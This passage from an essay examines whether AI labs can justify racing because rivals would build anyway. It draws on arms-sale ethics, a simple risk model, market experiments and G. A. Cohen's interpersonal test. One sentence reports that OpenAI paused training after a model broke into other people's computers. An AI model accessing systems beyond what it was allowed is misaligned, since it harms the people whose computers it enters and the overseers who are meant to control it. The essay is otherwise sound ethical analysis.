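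His first reply concerns evidence. A government that sells weapons without checking whether the buyer could get them elsewhere has not acted well just because the buyer turns out to have had other suppliers. Before the sale, it needs to know how many weapons the buyer wants and when, whether other suppliers can meet the demand, and what they would charge. If Britain sells more cheaply than the United States, the buyer can spend the savings on more weapons. Some British export licences set no limit on quantity, and the government keeps no record of the value of what it sells under them, so it can hardly know that those sales made no difference.

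Christensen adds that customers normally choose a supplier for a reason, such as quality or price, so we should presume that a sale makes a difference until someone shows otherwise. The same goes for AI. A lab that advertises its latest model as the best in the world is telling customers that they can't yet get the same thing elsewhere. Even if a rival will catch up in a few months, the lab has brought the technology forward by months that safety researchers could have used.

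In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen then supposes that the seller has done all this checking, and that the buyer would do as much damage with someone else's weapons. Even then, he argues, the seller can harm the victims by what the sale expresses. They see a foreign government arming the people who beat them, and reasonably conclude that it gives their interests little weight. Christensen calls the resulting loss of well-being an expressed harm. A consequentialist can count it because the victims must actually feel it, but the seller need not hold the attitude they infer. He compares an employer who turns down a black applicant because someone else is better qualified, but insults the applicant, even if unintentionally, by behaving in a way that reasonably suggests racism.

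Expressed harms matter to the argument because they add up. If Britain sells a consignment of tear gas, its sale replaces one by the United States. But both governments can offer to sell it, and both can invite the buyer to an arms fair, as Britain has done with Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. Each offer is another insult, so nobody can defend it by saying that another country would have made it instead.

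A seller might try to avoid the insult by selling only when the sale will make no difference. Christensen calls such a seller a conditional exporter, and doubts that victims could tell it from one that would sell regardless. Even if it has turned down other deals, it may have done so only to protect its reputation or avoid trouble with an ally. To be believed, it might have to do something costly, such as giving Hong Kong's democracy movement a large share of the profits. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are open to the same doubt, because a company has many reasons to stop training a model that has just broken into other people's computers.

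Expressed harm alone probably can't settle the case against the labs. It is insulting to hear a company estimate the chance that AI will kill you and then carry on building it, but the insult is small beside the deaths themselves, or beside the diseases that AI might cure. Christensen grants that expressed harm is not decisive, and assumes for the sake of argument that any benefits of the arms sales would exist without them. The distinction between acts that replace one another and acts that add up is more useful here. If a company buys a chatbot from Anthropic, it may not buy one from OpenAI. But the money Anthropic raises, the researchers it trains and the pressure it puts on OpenAI to release models sooner mostly add to the race.

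### When the rival is worse

Britain has defended some of its arms sales with the bolder argument that they give it influence over the buyer. Jeremy Hunt, then foreign secretary, wrote in 2019 that cutting off Saudi Arabia over its bombing of Yemen would "surrender our influence". On this view, selling weapons lets British officials urge the Saudi military to spare civilians, which another supplier might not bother to do. Frontier labs make a similar claim about their own influence.

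Whether the claim is true depends on what would happen otherwise. Christensen's *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* describes three possibilities, which apply fairly easily to AI.

| If Britain did not sell | If a careful lab did not build |
|---|---|
| Another supplier would gain similar influence | Another lab would be just as careful |
| The war would go on, with little outside influence | The race would go on without a careful lab |
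| The Saudis could not fight as brutally | The race would slow down |

The careful lab does good only if the middle row is right. In the top row its presence changes nothing, and in the bottom row it makes matters worse. Christensen concludes that the British argument fails in this case, though he does not reject it in principle. Britain has not plausibly used its influence to do enough good to offset the harm, and that influence also gave it a greater duty to rescue the victims.

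Cases of this kind fall under the name "the moral problem of worse actors". The problem arises when four conditions hold.

1. The act would ordinarily be wrong.
2. If you don't do it, someone else will, with much worse results.
3. You can reliably foresee both of these things.
4. Only one of you can do it at a time.

The oil company Talisman came close to meeting all four. Around the turn of the century, it owned part of an oil venture in Sudan, when the government was using oil revenue to fight a civil war. Human rights campaigners pressed the company to leave, and it sold its stake to an Indian state oil company that was less susceptible to such pressure. The Canadian government, which had regularly raised human rights abuses with Sudan, lost influence there.

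It is hard to believe that the prospect of a worse replacement never matters. If George could foresee that his replacement would develop a weapon that would kill hundreds of millions of people, that would surely be a reason to take the job. But a small improvement doesn't seem enough to create a duty to take part. Suppose an officer knows that if he refuses to massacre a thousand villagers, his deputy will do it and also break one more person's finger. The officer still has no duty to lead the massacre.

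Between these extremes, a worse rival may make a bad act permissible without making it good, and the person who does it still owes something to those it harms. George should do such work rarely, say openly that it is objectionable, do it in the least harmful way he can, support rules that would close such laboratories, and help pay for the damage. An oil company may be sincere if it reluctantly stays in one badly governed country because a worse competitor would replace it, but it probably isn't if it seeks out every dictator it can find and makes the same argument each time.

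The excuse deserves less weight when it is less certain that a worse actor would step in, or when that actor would be only slightly worse. The labs have trouble meeting the third condition because they have to predict both their rivals' conduct and the behaviour of AI systems that do not exist yet. They have more trouble with the fourth. While Talisman held its stake in Sudan, the Indian company could not hold the same one, but OpenAI can still train a model when Anthropic trains one. A careful lab does not take a careless lab's place unless it can stop the careless lab from building or make that lab's systems safer.

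Opponents of abolishing the British slave trade also argued that other nations would ship more slaves if Britain stopped. William Pitt, the prime minister, answered first that they would not, because France was busy with a revolt in its main Caribbean colony and other countries lacked the capital. He then asked how such an evil could ever end if every nation waited for the whole world to agree. The labs' critics can make both replies, but the second does not require predicting what rivals will do.

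### Fifteen per cent against thirty

In an online argument about Anthropic in 2025, one participant imagined an employee who thinks catastrophe is 15% likely if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30% likely if another company does. These numbers alone don't show that Anthropic should build it, because a lab that joins the race may not win, and one more competitor may make everyone hurry.

Let *q* be the chance that the lab leads if it enters. Let *s* be the number of percentage points that its entry adds to the risk by speeding everyone up, whoever leads. If the lab stays out, the risk is 30%. If it enters, the risk in per cent is

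15*q* + 30(1 − *q*) + *s* = 30 − 15*q* + *s*.

So entering reduces the risk only if *s* is less than 15*q*.

| Chance that the lab leads | Risk if entry adds nothing | Risk if entry adds 2 points | Risk if entry adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 17% | 20% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 24.5% | 27.5% |
| 25% | 26.25% | 28.25% | 31.25% |
| 10% | 28.5% | 30.5% | 33.5% |

Even a lab that believes it is twice as safe as its rivals should sometimes stay out of the race. With a one-in-four chance of leading, it should enter if its presence adds 2 percentage points to the risk, but not if it adds 5. With a one-in-ten chance, it should stay out even if its presence adds only 2.

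Defenders of Anthropic would say that this leaves out the good a lab can do without leading, through safety research that others copy or laws it helps to pass. Suppose a lab with a one-in-ten chance of leading makes its rivals slightly more careful, so that the risk when one of them leads falls from 30% to 28%. If its entry adds 2 points of risk, the total is now 28.7% rather than 30.5%, and entering looks right again because the risk would be 30% if the lab stayed out. The conclusion therefore depends on a two-point guess about the lab's influence, which nobody can observe directly.

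The calculation also assumes that only the leader's AI is dangerous. If the careful lab builds its system and the rival then builds one anyway, the world faces both risks. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5%, compared with 30% if only the rival builds. The original comparison therefore works only if the careful lab uses its lead to prevent the second risk, and it needs a plan for doing so.

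The lab could also stop building, explain why, and campaign for joint restraint. Suppose this has a chance *p* of bringing about a slowdown that cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. The risk is then 30 − 20*p* percent. If *p* is above about 9%, this is lower than the risk from entering with a one-in-four chance of leading and 2 points of added risk. The lab may reply that governments listen more to companies at the frontier. That could well be true, but the lab should then compare campaigning from the frontier with campaigning after it stops, rather than assume that only one is possible.

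### A rule against building it

Some participants in the same online argument thought nobody should make these calculations at all. One critic of Anthropic argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method that is slightly less likely to work. On this view, building a machine that could kill everyone is worse than murder, and the fact that others are building one does not make it permissible.

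A defender of strategies like Anthropic's answered that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critic replied that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. The defender then said that nuclear weapons put everyone at risk, but many people who want them abolished would not want their own country to give them up alone. He agreed that a lab would be highly reckless to continue if it were the only one that could cause extinction, because stopping would remove the danger. Since no lab can remove the danger alone, he wanted each to do whatever lowered the risk most.

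The two were closer than they seemed, because the critic also defended the rule by its consequences. The critic argued that people are bad at predicting what will follow when they lie, steal or kill for a good cause, so they do better by treating some acts as forbidden. The defender replied that we then have to ask whether this particular rule has good consequences, and that rules developed for ordinary life may not suit a situation this strange.

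The defender is right that a ban on anything that might contribute to extinction would be too broad. He pointed out that even writing about the dangers of AI may have drawn people into the field and sped it up. But a narrower rule avoids this problem by forbidding anyone to impose a substantial risk of death on people who have not accepted it. A lab that thinks its own system has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe breaks that rule, whatever its rivals do.

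The labs are not covered by the exception that lets surgeons operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die if they wait, because the public can answer and the labs have had years to ask. Nuclear weapons are not a close parallel either. A country keeps them partly to deter others from using theirs, but one lab's dangerous model does not make a rival's model any less likely to escape. The first lab's model might help people defend themselves against the rival's, as Pachocki hopes, but this would have to be shown.

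If there is an exception for emergencies, someone has to decide whether acting is less risky than waiting. At present the labs decide this themselves, using their own estimates, and they stand to make a great deal of money if they decide to act.

### How readily people use the excuse

Some evidence suggests that people find "someone else will do it" too convincing when they stand to gain. Falk and Szech (2016) note that defendants at the Nuremberg trials used such arguments to excuse their part in Nazi atrocities. Economists have since tested the excuse in experiments with much smaller stakes.

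In a series of experiments, Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied whether people use the "replacement excuse", that someone else would do it anyway, to justify narrowly self-interested acts when a competitor might take the deal. The 2017 working-paper version reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but that without such a norm they were more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version concludes only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse's effect.

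A norm was not enough in a later experiment. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets in which people earned money by trading, but each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market each person could trade one unit, and in another three, so a person who held back could reduce the total. In a third, any trader could serve the whole market, so holding back achieved nothing if others were willing to trade.

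| Market | Share who tried to trade for a tiny gain and a large harm |
|---|---|
| One unit each | 16% |
| Three units each | 32% |
| Any trader can serve the whole market | 83% |

In the third market, people traded about as much as they would have if they had not cared about the vaccines at all. Yet they judged trading to be about as inappropriate there as in the other two markets, so they had stopped acting on their moral views rather than changed them. The same thing happened when the researchers grouped together only people with middling scruples, so the least scrupulous traders were not the cause. People also traded more when the researchers led them to believe that more of the others were trading.

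The excuse can influence people even when the rules of the market stay the same. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, surveyed 2,414 people in Germany and offered them choices such as a cheap flight or a more expensive train journey from Munich to Paris. Some of the choices actually paid the participant or funded cuts in carbon emissions. The researchers told some people that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In the preliminary results, this made people more likely to choose the polluting option, particularly for travel and clothing. They also expected more selfishness from others and needed less money to set aside their moral concerns.

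These participants were trading vaccines and plane tickets for a few euros, and the heads of AI labs may reason more carefully about extinction. But lab heads also have far more to gain, and they hear the excuse from colleagues every day. Ziegler and colleagues found the most selfish behaviour in the market that most resembles the race as the labs describe it, where no company can reduce the total by holding back. In that market, participants' disapproval of their own conduct hardly restrained them. Ziegler and colleagues argue that such a gap between norms and conduct strengthens the case for regulation.

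## Who is speaking: G. A. Cohen's interpersonal test

The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment could tell themselves that someone else would have cancelled the vaccines anyway, and none of them had to say so to a family waiting for one. An argument that convinces the person who gains from it can sound much worse when they say it to the people who lose. The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen turned this difference into a test of arguments in his Stanford lectures, *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991).

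It often matters who is speaking, even when nobody has done anything very wrong. Suppose a Californian driving in another state turns right at a red light, not knowing the rules are different there. A bystander can say that he isn't to blame because he doesn't know the local rule. This argument is sound, but the driver can't make it himself, since he would have to know the rule to do so. Similarly, someone whose car is at the garage can grumble to a friend about the slow buses, but hardly to a fellow passenger who has no car and takes the bus every day.

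Cohen was mainly interested in a more troubling kind of case, in which the speaker's own choices make one of the premises true.

### The kidnapper and the high earner

A kidnapper is holding a child for ransom, and a friend of the family reasons as follows.

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper will not return this child unless the parents pay him.
3. So the parents should pay him.

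Paying may encourage more kidnapping, and it gives in to a vile threat. But a child's life often outweighs these reasons not to pay, and the friend may well be right.

Now suppose the kidnapper makes the same argument to the parents, with "I" in place of "the kidnapper". The premises are still true, and the conclusion still follows. He may even be helping the parents, if they did not yet know how to get their child back. But he should be ashamed to make the argument, because he is the reason the second premise is true. The parents can ask anyone who makes it how he knows that the kidnapper won't release the child without payment, but only the kidnapper has to explain why he won't.

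As Cohen says, most of the kidnapper's wrong lies in holding the child, not in talking about it. In *Jazz Bands, Camping Trips and Decommodification*, a sympathetic study of Cohen, Vrousalis (2012) distinguishes making the premise true from voicing it, and complains that Cohen never quite settles whether voicing it can be shameful when making it true was innocent. The question hardly matters for the kidnapper, who is obviously in the wrong. The test is more useful when the speaker's part in making the premise true is easy to overlook.

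Cohen's own target was the British tax cut of March 1988, when the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, lowered the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Defenders of low top taxes argued that talented people work harder when they keep more of their pay, and that the extra work benefits the poor. Cohen accepted the economics for the sake of argument. He imagined well-paid managers and professionals making this case to people on low wages or benefits: Public policy should help the worst off, which means you. If the top rate goes back to 60%, we will work less and you will be poorer, so the rate should stay at 40%.

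A poor listener can ask why they would work less at the higher rate, when they would still be much better off than he is if they worked just as hard. They cannot answer that their high pay is necessary to help him, because it is necessary only if they would work less without it.

Cohen accepts some answers. Overworked surgeons might lead miserable lives if they did the same work for less money, so the extra pay makes up for the misery and leaves no real inequality to justify. Others might be literally unable to keep up their effort. In Vrousalis's terms, the issue is whether they can't or won't. High earners might instead say that they deserve the money or have a right to whatever the market will pay. Cohen rejects these claims, but he doesn't use this test against them. He directs it at people whose whole defence is the benefit to the poor, often because they think it avoids controversial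 claims about who deserves what.

### Comprehensive justification

Cohen generalized from these cases. "We should do A because they will do B" may justify doing A, but he calls it a comprehensive justification only if they are also justified in doing B. A country may be right to imprison burglars, for example, but its policy lacks a comprehensive justification because nobody can justify the burglary. Cohen sees no paradox in this, since the need for prisons is a sign that something has gone wrong in a society.

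The interpersonal test checks whether a justification is comprehensive, which requires that it hold up when any member of society presents it to any other. The argument fails if some speakers would face a fair question that they could not answer and that would not arise if someone else were speaking. It may still give other people a good reason to go along with the policy, as the kidnapper's argument does for the parents.

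A justificatory community is a group of people who think it appropriate to ask one another such questions. When Harold Wilson was prime minister, British governments defended some of their economic policies by saying that international bankers, the "gnomes of Zurich", would punish anything else. Nobody expected the government to ask the bankers to justify themselves, because they were foreigners whose reactions Britain had to plan for. British academics who wanted higher pay, by contrast, warned that without it academics would go abroad, and many of those who gave the warning were themselves thinking of leaving. Cohen noticed that they said "Academics will go abroad" and not "We'll go abroad", which spared them from saying whether they ought to go.

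Such arguments depend heavily on the word "necessary". The American philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just if they are necessary to improve the position of the worst off. Johannsen explains in *Cohen on Rawls* that an inequality may be necessary whatever anyone intends, for example because people in very stressful training need expensive leisure to get through it, or only because talented people would refuse to produce more without it. Cohen calls the first the strict sense of "necessary" and the second the lax sense. His example is a doctor who can get £40,000 for a hospital post, when about £15,000 would cover what she needs to do the job and any special burdens. If she would turn the post down without the other £25,000, that money is necessary only in the lax sense.

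AI labs make claims of both kinds. Amodei says that researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from current models but could not from those of 2023. If he is right, it was strictly necessary for someone to train fairly capable models before anyone could learn to make them safe. Pachocki claims that OpenAI has to pursue recursive self-improvement to remain at the frontier. But the fastest labs set the frontier, so how fast a lab must go to stay there depends on how fast its rivals choose to go. Racing is therefore necessary for that purpose only in the lax sense.

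But Cohen's doctor makes her own high salary necessary, while Pachocki points mainly to what other companies do. Whether this difference helps OpenAI depends on whether it is speaking for itself or alongside those companies.

### The race argument with different speakers

Suppose there are three leading labs, A, B and C. The table shows how the central premise of the race argument changes depending on who states it, and what a listener can fairly ask in reply.

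| Speaker and listener | Premise | What the listener can ask |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst, to anyone | If A stops, B and C will carry on. | How do you know? |
| A minister, to voters | If our labs stop, China's will carry on. | How do you know, and why do you let our own labs race one another? |
| A, to B | If we stop, you will carry on. | Would you stop if we did? |
| A, to the public | If we stop, B and C will carry on. | Would you stop if they did, and how far are they racing because of you? |
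| A, B and C, to the public | If any one of us stops, the rest of us will carry on. | Why don't you all stop? |

The argument is easiest for an analyst to make. When Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations described the industry's "collective fatalism", he needed to give evidence that it existed, but he did not have to defend it. If the evidence is good, a government can plan around that fatalism. The analyst has still not given a comprehensive justification for A's conduct, because B and C may not be justified in continuing.

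A minister's position depends on which race he is defending. Scott Bessent said the US would not pause because China would not, and he spoke of China roughly as Wilson's ministers spoke of the bankers. Since he cannot regulate Chinese developers, voters can ask him only whether his prediction is true. But if he defends the speed at which American labs race one another, he is defending something his government could try to slow and that continues partly because his government allows it.

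His argument would also sound different in Beijing. A Chinese official could answer that China cannot pause because the Americans won't, and cite President Trump's refusal to slow down. Cohen gives an example of such an exchange from 1991, when Lithuania was trying to leave the Soviet Union. The generals in Moscow could tell the Lithuanian leaders that bloodshed should be avoided and that the army would intervene if they persisted, so they should give up. The Lithuanians could reply that they would persist even if the army intervened, so the generals should not intervene. The exchange ends there if neither side thinks it owes the other a justification, but if both do, each has to explain why it is right to do what it says it will do.

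Two labs that talk to each other are in a similar position, except that each cites what the other will do. Lab A says it would slow down if Lab B did, and B says the same about A. If both are sincere, their only remaining reason to race each other is doubt about the other's word, and they should discuss how to remove that doubt. If B admits it would keep racing even if A stopped, B has some other reason, such as profit or the wish to be first, and has to defend it.

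The labs mostly address the public one at a time, and the race argument is strongest in that setting. A lab that says its rivals will carry on is describing someone else's conduct, so it looks more like the friend of the family than the kidnapper. Amodei says that if one company doesn't build AI, others will do so nearly as fast. His sentence is entirely in the third person, like "Academics will go abroad", and doesn't mention that Anthropic is one of the "others" to its rivals.

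A member of the public might ask the lab whether it can't slow down or won't. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 make it hard to believe that a lab can't, at least for short periods. A lab might do better to argue that slowing down would place a special burden on it, because in Gan's model a lab that slows almost to a halt by itself gives up nearly all its chance of winning. That loss is real, but Cohen excuses the surgeons only if they would end up worse off than other people, and the owners of a lab that lost the race would probably still be far richer than most of the people it had put at risk.

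The lab might instead say that anyone in its position would do the same. Cohen considered this reply from the rich, who might tell the poor, "if you were in our shoes you would feel the same way." He answered that neither side really knows what the poor person would do, and that the reply would not help the rich much even if it were true. A slave owner could truthfully tell a slave that he too would have kept slaves if born into the owner's class, but the slave would have no reason to be impressed.

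When the labs speak together, they can no longer refer to the other labs as "they". "If any one of us stops, the rest of us will carry on" may be true, but it doesn't answer the public's question, which is why they don't all stop. The labs can only reply that each of them carries on because the others do. In a similar exchange written by Cohen, a poor person tells a rich one that the rich should not demand so much. The rich person replies that this has nothing to do with him, because the fact is that "we (I, and the others) do". His reply fails because he includes himself in the "we" whose behaviour he says has nothing to do with him.

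The *Pacing the Frontier* statement comes closest to a joint declaration of this sort. But its signatories cited competitive pressure as a reason for a government to help, which is sensible when no company trusts the rest. If the companies cited that pressure to show that they are all entitled to keep racing, the argument would fail, because the pressure on each comes largely from the others.

### The circle

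Suppose a member of the public visits three labs separately. Lab A says it is justified in racing because Lab B will race anyway. B says the same about C, and C says the same about A. All three statements may be true, if each lab would slow down only when it was sure the next one would too.

A's defence is a comprehensive justification only if B is justified in racing. B's is comprehensive only if C is justified, and C's only if A is. A's defence therefore depends on A being justified, which is what it was meant to show. Each lab has given a reason for its own racing, but there is still no reason why all three should be racing. Adding a fourth lab would not solve this problem.

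The same thing happens when the front row at a concert stands up and someone in a wheelchair behind them asks the whole row to sit. Each person in the row can truthfully say that sitting down alone would hardly help, because his neighbours would still block most of the view. But the row as a whole doesn't have that excuse, because everyone in it could see just as well if they all sat.

An economist might object that there is nothing wrong with this kind of circular reasoning, since in the stag hunt described earlier, a lab that races because the others do is choosing reasonably. But a lab that slows because the others do is choosing just as reasonably, so the same reasoning supports both outcomes. It explains only why a lab already in a race stays in it. The public wants to know why there should be a race at all, when the labs could all slow down and would prefer that.

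A lab can break out of the circle by citing something other than another lab in it, but its argument then relies on more than the bare statement that others will build the technology. C might say that it is racing a Chinese developer that would carry on whatever the American labs did. If this is true, C's reason does not lead back to A, and neither A nor B can make it false. But it supports only the speed C needs to stay ahead of that developer, and the Chinese developer may cite the American labs as its own reason, creating a larger circle. C might also say that the world is safer with C in front because it is more careful than A and B. C would need evidence for this claim about its own merits, just as the high earners would have to argue for desert if they relied on it.

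The circle, in which three labs each name a single rival, is a simplification. Real labs give several reasons at once, and they may cite the whole field. But citing the whole field does not help them much, because the other companies in it can do the same.

### How a lab differs from a kidnapper

The comparison is unfair to the labs in some ways. A kidnapper can end the whole threat by releasing the child, but if one lab stopped racing, the others would continue, perhaps a little more slowly.

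Cohen met the same difficulty with high earners, since no individual doctor or manager can make it true that talented people work less when taxes rise. He answered with the example of a large band of kidnappers, one of whom tells the parents that giving "us" the money is the only way to get the child back. The others could easily guard the child without him, but that does not make his position justifiable. Cohen allowed that someone in a group may be less responsible than someone who acts alone. He also thought it didn't matter whether the group was organized, which is important here because the labs are rivals with no common plan.

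This answers a lab that says only that it is dispensable. It may not answer a lab like Anthropic, which says it is there to make things better. Suppose one of the kidnappers stays because he treats the child kindly and his replacement would not. He might be right to stay, but he would still have no standing to tell the parents that the ransom is unavoidable, and they would want to know what he was doing to get the child released.

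The philosopher Chris Bertram (2009) raised a related worry about large groups in *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*, a blog post on the book in which Cohen reprinted the lectures. In a society of many millions, it does not seem obviously wrong for someone to describe how high earners behave as a fact beyond his control. And if everyone in a similar job earns a high salary, it might be too much to ask one person to make a large sacrifice alone. A commenter on the post, Matt Steinglass, added that it makes little sense to call a prediction about what one's whole class will do blackmail, because a class has no single will. Both points are much weaker for AI. There are about four leading labs in the United States, their chief executives know one another, and several of them agreed in public within a few days in September. What each lab will do next depends heavily on a few people,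 who could ask one another what they plan to do.

Cohen would accept part of what Bertram says. He wanted to know how talented people would behave in a just society, where others like them would also work for modest pay, and he said he was not imagining a population of lone moral heroes. Likewise, even if the race argument fails the test, it does not follow that any one lab must stop while the others continue. The labs cannot justify their collective conduct to the public.

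The kidnapper also took the child to get the ransom, whereas a lab may sincerely wish that nobody were racing. This important difference in character also affects how each can defend its actions. The kidnapper has no honest answer when the parents ask why he won't release the child, but a lab that wants the race to end can answer that it would stop if the others did, and can try to prove it.

But the public's question remains even if the high earners are sincere. They did not make anyone poor in order to get a tax cut, and Cohen grants that they may not be threatening anybody. On one common definition, a person who says he will do something is warning you, not threatening you, if he would do it even when telling you gave him no leverage. By that definition, a kidnapper who has grown fond of the child and would rather keep it than return it unpaid is only warning the parents, though they would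 take little comfort from that.

Other differences between the kidnapper and a lab are harder to weigh. The kidnapper can offer only the return of what he took, whereas a lab may help to cure diseases. On the other hand, parents who pay the ransom can expect to get their child back, but if the public accepts the race argument, the best it can expect is a somewhat more careful company in the lead while the danger continues.

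### Demands and offers

The political theorist Harrison Frye defends high pay against Cohen in "Incentives, Offers, and Community" (2017). He distinguishes incentives that talented people demand from those that are part of an offer. If I refuse to do my share until you pay me extra, I am making a demand. I am making an offer if I propose to do something more for you at a price, since you can turn me down and be no worse off than if we had never met. It seems harsh to treat someone who makes such an offer as a milder sort of kidnapper.

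A lab could say that it too is only offering a service, since it builds a useful system that nobody has to buy. This is quite a good defence of selling chatbots. It works less well for the race, because an offer is something the other person can refuse. People who never buy anything from a lab are still exposed to the catastrophe it might cause, and they cannot refuse that risk.

The lab might reply that it offers the public protection from worse labs. On this view, the public is already in danger, and the lab's entry is supposed to reduce that danger. But if the lab's own racing causes part of it, whether the offer leaves people better off depends on how much danger they would face if the lab had never entered the race.

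Cohen's lectures also contain an answer to Frye, although he gave them long before Frye wrote. Cohen assumed only that high earners could go on working as they do now, that this would help people who are cold in winter, that the high earners would still be much better off themselves, and that they would refuse. He never relied on the claim that they threaten the poor. Calling the arrangement an offer does not explain the refusal. Frye's distinction still has some force against Cohen, because people surely don't owe one another every useful thing they could do. It has less force when someone has put others in danger, because they are entitled to ask him to stop whether or not anyone has made them an offer.

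### Room for one's own projects

Cohen accepted that everyone may pursue their own interests to some reasonable extent, even at some cost to people who are badly off. Philosophers call this a personal prerogative. Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, argued that accepting this prerogative required Cohen to concede a good deal more.

Estlund describes two brothers, Paul and Peter, who share their family home. Paul enjoys running a small restaurant and earns about $30,000 a year. Peter does the housework, which he finds a burden. Paul dreams of becoming a doctor in a poor area, and Peter dreams of being a musician. Paul will become a doctor only for $100,000 a year, because on less Peter would have to keep doing the chores instead of taking up music, and it would be unfair for Paul alone to fulfil his dream. Paul's demand leads to inequality,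 but he is hardly being greedy.

Estlund reasons that if people may put their own interests first to some extent, they may surely do the same for the people they love. They may also act on moral duties that outweigh the needs of the poor, and on moral considerations that matter less than those needs but more than a mere preference. Together, these permissions could leave a society of decent people with a lot of inequality. Estlund does not know how much, and he thinks Cohen doesn't either.

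The heads of AI labs could use the same list. They may want to succeed, they may feel loyal to their staff, they owe something to investors who trusted them, and they may think of patients who would die waiting for a drug that AI could discover sooner. None of these reasons is shameful, and a lab that gave them would at least have stopped pretending that its rivals leave it no choice.

Cohen's answer in the lectures was that a modest right to look after oneself could not justify the extremes of wealth and poverty in the Britain of his day. Bertram likewise takes Cohen's position to be that actual inequalities vastly exceed whatever the prerogative allows. Estlund thinks this is the wrong comparison, because Cohen's quarrel was with Rawls, whose just society would be much more equal than Britain. That is a fair point in a dispute about Rawls, but the race is taking place in the actual world,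 and its stakes are far larger than a gap in pay. Even Estlund says that the prerogatives he defends do not excuse the unbridled pursuit of one's own interests.

Withholding help also differs from causing danger. If Paul keeps his restaurant, the poor go without a doctor they never had, whereas a lab that keeps racing adds to a risk of death for people who would have been safer without it. We usually allow people much more freedom to refuse a favour than to impose a risk. In one of Estlund's own examples, someone who has carelessly driven over a neighbour's prize garden must spend his spare time repairing it if the neighbour wants him to, even if he could have spent that time writing free educational software. If a duty to repair a garden comes before good works, a duty not to endanger people probably comes before a great deal of ambition, and before some good works as well.

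The point about patients is the hardest to answer, because a delay might also cause deaths. But a lab that relies on it is arguing that the benefits of speed outweigh the danger. That would be a reason to build quickly even if the lab had no rivals, so the lab is no longer relying on the race argument.

### Do the labs owe the public an answer?

The test has little force if the labs and the public have no obligation to justify themselves to each other. In the discussion under Bertram's post, the philosopher Jon Mandle argued that modern liberal democracies are not justificatory communities and shouldn't be. He said he may have to explain his religious beliefs to other members of his church and his working hours to his wife, but "that's just what I want" is a good enough answer to his fellow citizens. He also imagined a religious minority that could save everybody money by joining the majority's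 church, because fewer buildings and priests would be needed. The minority cannot justify its faith to people who don't share it, but in his view it surely does no injustice by keeping it.

Another philosopher, Ingrid Robeyns, was not convinced, and said that someone who uses roads, schools and hospitals and can contribute to them, but chooses not to, does owe the people who pay for them an explanation. Mandle conceded that this might be true in extreme cases but denied that people must explain every preference that happens to affect public policy. Bertram agreed with him about religion but doubted that religion was relevant, because Cohen was writing about how people share the benefits and burdens of cooperation.

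Mandle seems to be right about this in ordinary life, but that does little to help the labs. He wanted to protect choices that are nobody else's business, and a company that says its product might kill everyone can hardly claim that its speed is a private matter. Mandle also accepted that citizens must justify the design of the tax system to one another in terms that others can accept, and rules on how fast companies may develop a dangerous technology look much more like a tax system than a religion.

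Cohen tried to avoid settling how far such communities extend. He noted that some people may see no reason for one between the rich and the poor, while others may think it should include all human beings. This matters for AI because a catastrophe would also harm people outside the United States. If the labs owed an answer only to Americans, most of the people they put at risk would get none.

Failing the test is also not quite the same as acting unjustly. Sean Aas, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that Cohen shows at most that people who demand incentives damage a certain kind of community, and that calling this an injustice requires a further premise. So a critic cannot conclude from the circle of labs alone that each lab is doing wrong. The critic also needs something like the rule against imposing serious risks on people who have not agreed to them. Without that rule,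 the test shows only that the labs have not yet given the public a justification, even if what they have said about one another is true.

A lab could still decline to give a justification, on the ground that it answers to its shareholders and to the law. Cohen compares people who take this attitude to Martians. We may be able to predict what Martians will do, and we would be wise to take precautions, but we don't expect to reason with them. A lab that took this attitude would avoid the public's questions, but it would also lose any claim to the public's trust in its judgement about when to slow down. The government would then have good reason to treat the lab like other hazards, by working out what it is likely to do and restricting it in advance.

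## Can a lab treat its own future choices as fixed?

A government and a lab's leaders can both predict what the lab will do, but the leaders also decide whether that prediction comes true.

Suppose a lab's directors meet to discuss a six-month pause, and one of them says there is no point because "we will race anyway". An outside analyst could have good evidence for that forecast, but the directors are there to decide whether the lab will race. If they accept the forecast as a premise, they are deciding to race without considering a pause, and the forecast may come true only because they believed it.

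Predicting one's own choice makes more sense when the choice comes later and can't be settled now. A recovering alcoholic who expects to drink if he goes to a party has good reason to stay home. His prediction helps him stay sober, while the director's prediction only lets the board avoid choosing.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers usually discuss this problem through an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986), adapted from an earlier one by Holly Smith. A journal invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he can do. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declined, the journal would get a passable review from someone else. The question is whether he should accept.

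The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the two main answers. Actualists say the professor should decline because of what he would do after accepting. Possibilists say he should accept, since accepting is part of the best series of acts he could perform over the rest of his life.

The professor may follow only the first half of possibilism's advice, accepting the review but never writing it, which produces the worst outcome because the journal is left waiting. The advice seems unsuited to him because it ignores the obvious fact that he may not follow through.

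Actualism has the opposite fault. The philosophers Timmerman and Cohen object that it lets people avoid moral obligations. Procrastinate gets out of the review by being lazy, when a conscientious colleague would have to take it on. Actualism can also imply that someone should do something nasty. A man might be so spiteful that he will slash his neighbour's tyres unless he scratches the paint. Under actualism, he should scratch the paint, even though he could leave the car alone.

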